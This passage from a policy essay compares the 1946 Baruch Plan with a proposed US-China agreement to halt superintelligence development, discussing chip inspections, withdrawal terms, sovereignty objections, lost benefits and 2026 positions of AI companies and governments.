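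The alternative is to make violations take longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if countries dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely instead on verification and willingness to enforce the rules. A compromise might be to remove, from sites that only answer users, the very fast connections that large training runs need. A government could reinstall them, but buying and fitting the equipment would take time, and resident inspectors would easily notice it.

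### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues describe an agreement in enough detail to show where these problems arise. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first members. Other countries with strong influence over AI could join later. Keeping the Council small would let it change the rules quickly, which matters because a new training method can make a threshold obsolete. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

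The agreement would aim for worldwide membership. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped. The two countries would offer others security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and put economic pressure on those that refused to join.

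Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would develop monitoring built into the chips so that it could later allow more uses with fewer visits. It could also carry out challenge inspections, and each of the two leading countries could use its own intelligence and draw its own conclusions. This avoids one weakness of the Baruch Plan, which depended on trust in a single agency that the Soviet Union expected Americans to dominate.

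Responses would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country continued toward superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or an attack.

These measures might stop a small country, but they seem much less likely to stop either of the two countries that lead the Council. If decisions there require both to agree, each can block a finding against itself, as the permanent members can at the United Nations. If decisions don't require both, either country could be outvoted on its own security, which neither is likely to accept. In practice, the United States would comply because it expected China to resume training otherwise, and China would comply for the same reason. Each government would use the technical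 evidence mainly to check whether the other was still complying.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also expect strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project through which development would continue. This could take decades. They accept that leaders might have to choose between the risk of a rival's secret project and the risk of ending the agreement themselves.

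North Korea's exit shows why the terms of withdrawal deserve as much attention as the inspections. Three months' notice is longer than the 41 days in the table, so a country could give the required notice and then finish a very large run soon after it left. One remedy would be to keep the chips under seal for a year or two after a country gives notice. Nobody could force a great power to respect the seals, but breaking them would be a clear signal, and the country could not claim a right to do so.

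The order of the steps could again make agreement difficult. A first step that required both countries to declare all their data centers might reveal more about China than about the United States, because satellite images and company announcements already reveal many of the large American sites. China might also ask, much as the Soviet Union did, why it should reveal its sites before the United States gives up anything. The United States would give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues count as a drawback of their proposal.

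There are better ways to break this deadlock than there were in 1946, because both countries already have chips and models. They can exchange declarations on the same day and then switch off similar numbers of chips. If one cheats, the other can switch its chips back on, whereas the United States could not have taken back a bomb design after explaining it. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and reaching the full agreement in stages.

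### Sovereignty, power and lost benefits

Gromyko called international ownership of atomic plants "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because the agency would interfere in the internal affairs of states. An AI agreement is open to the same complaint, since inspectors would work inside private companies and some research would become illegal. Baruch answered that every treaty limits sovereignty to some extent, and that nations accept the limits freely because they gain from them.

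That answer works for the United States and China, which could refuse to sign. It is weaker for a country that joins under threat of sanctions, or that never joins and has its chip imports blocked. Scher and colleagues justify the pressure by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If that is true, other countries have a strong claim to interfere, but a government that doubts it will see two powerful countries using a speculative danger to keep a valuable technology from the rest.

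Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips, training runs and researchers. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because control of superintelligence might then rest with one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely superintelligence is. If it is close, a handful of people controlling it is plainly a greater threat to liberty than the agreement. If it is decades away or never comes, the agreement would create a permanent surveillance system with very little benefit. The safeguards would help in either case, but multilateral control offers limited protection when the founding members include an authoritarian state with no free press.

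The last objection is that a halt would deprive people of better medicines, cheaper services and faster research. The draft would allow existing models and specialized systems such as self-driving cars, so the loss would be small at first. It would grow every year, and if the halt lasted for decades, many people could die whom better AI might have saved.

Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify this. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. The worry is therefore common among researchers, but most respondents gave a lower figure, and nobody can reliably calculate the true one. A shorter pause would have fewer drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer an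 agreement that can last longer because they don't know how hard alignment will be.

### Where companies and governments stand

The 1946 proposals came from the US government, then the only one with atomic bombs, while much of the pressure for international action on AI in 2026 comes from inside the companies developing it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

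In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out possible American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

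Evaluators inside the companies would let the American government see new models earlier, and the waiting period would give it time to act on what the evaluators found. But the plan attracts suspicion because the companies helped suggest the rules they would have to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report from December. The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for instance by keeping out smaller competitors.

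The United States and China are discussing AI, including a channel for reporting incidents, but China objects to a slowdown. The channel could let one government ask the other about a suspicious training run before assuming the worst, but it would not limit what either could train.

China's position matters a great deal to Amodei's plan because American legislation would not bind Chinese companies. A single 90-day waiting period could use up most of the roughly three-month lead of the best public American models over the best downloadable Chinese one, unless Chinese developers waited too.
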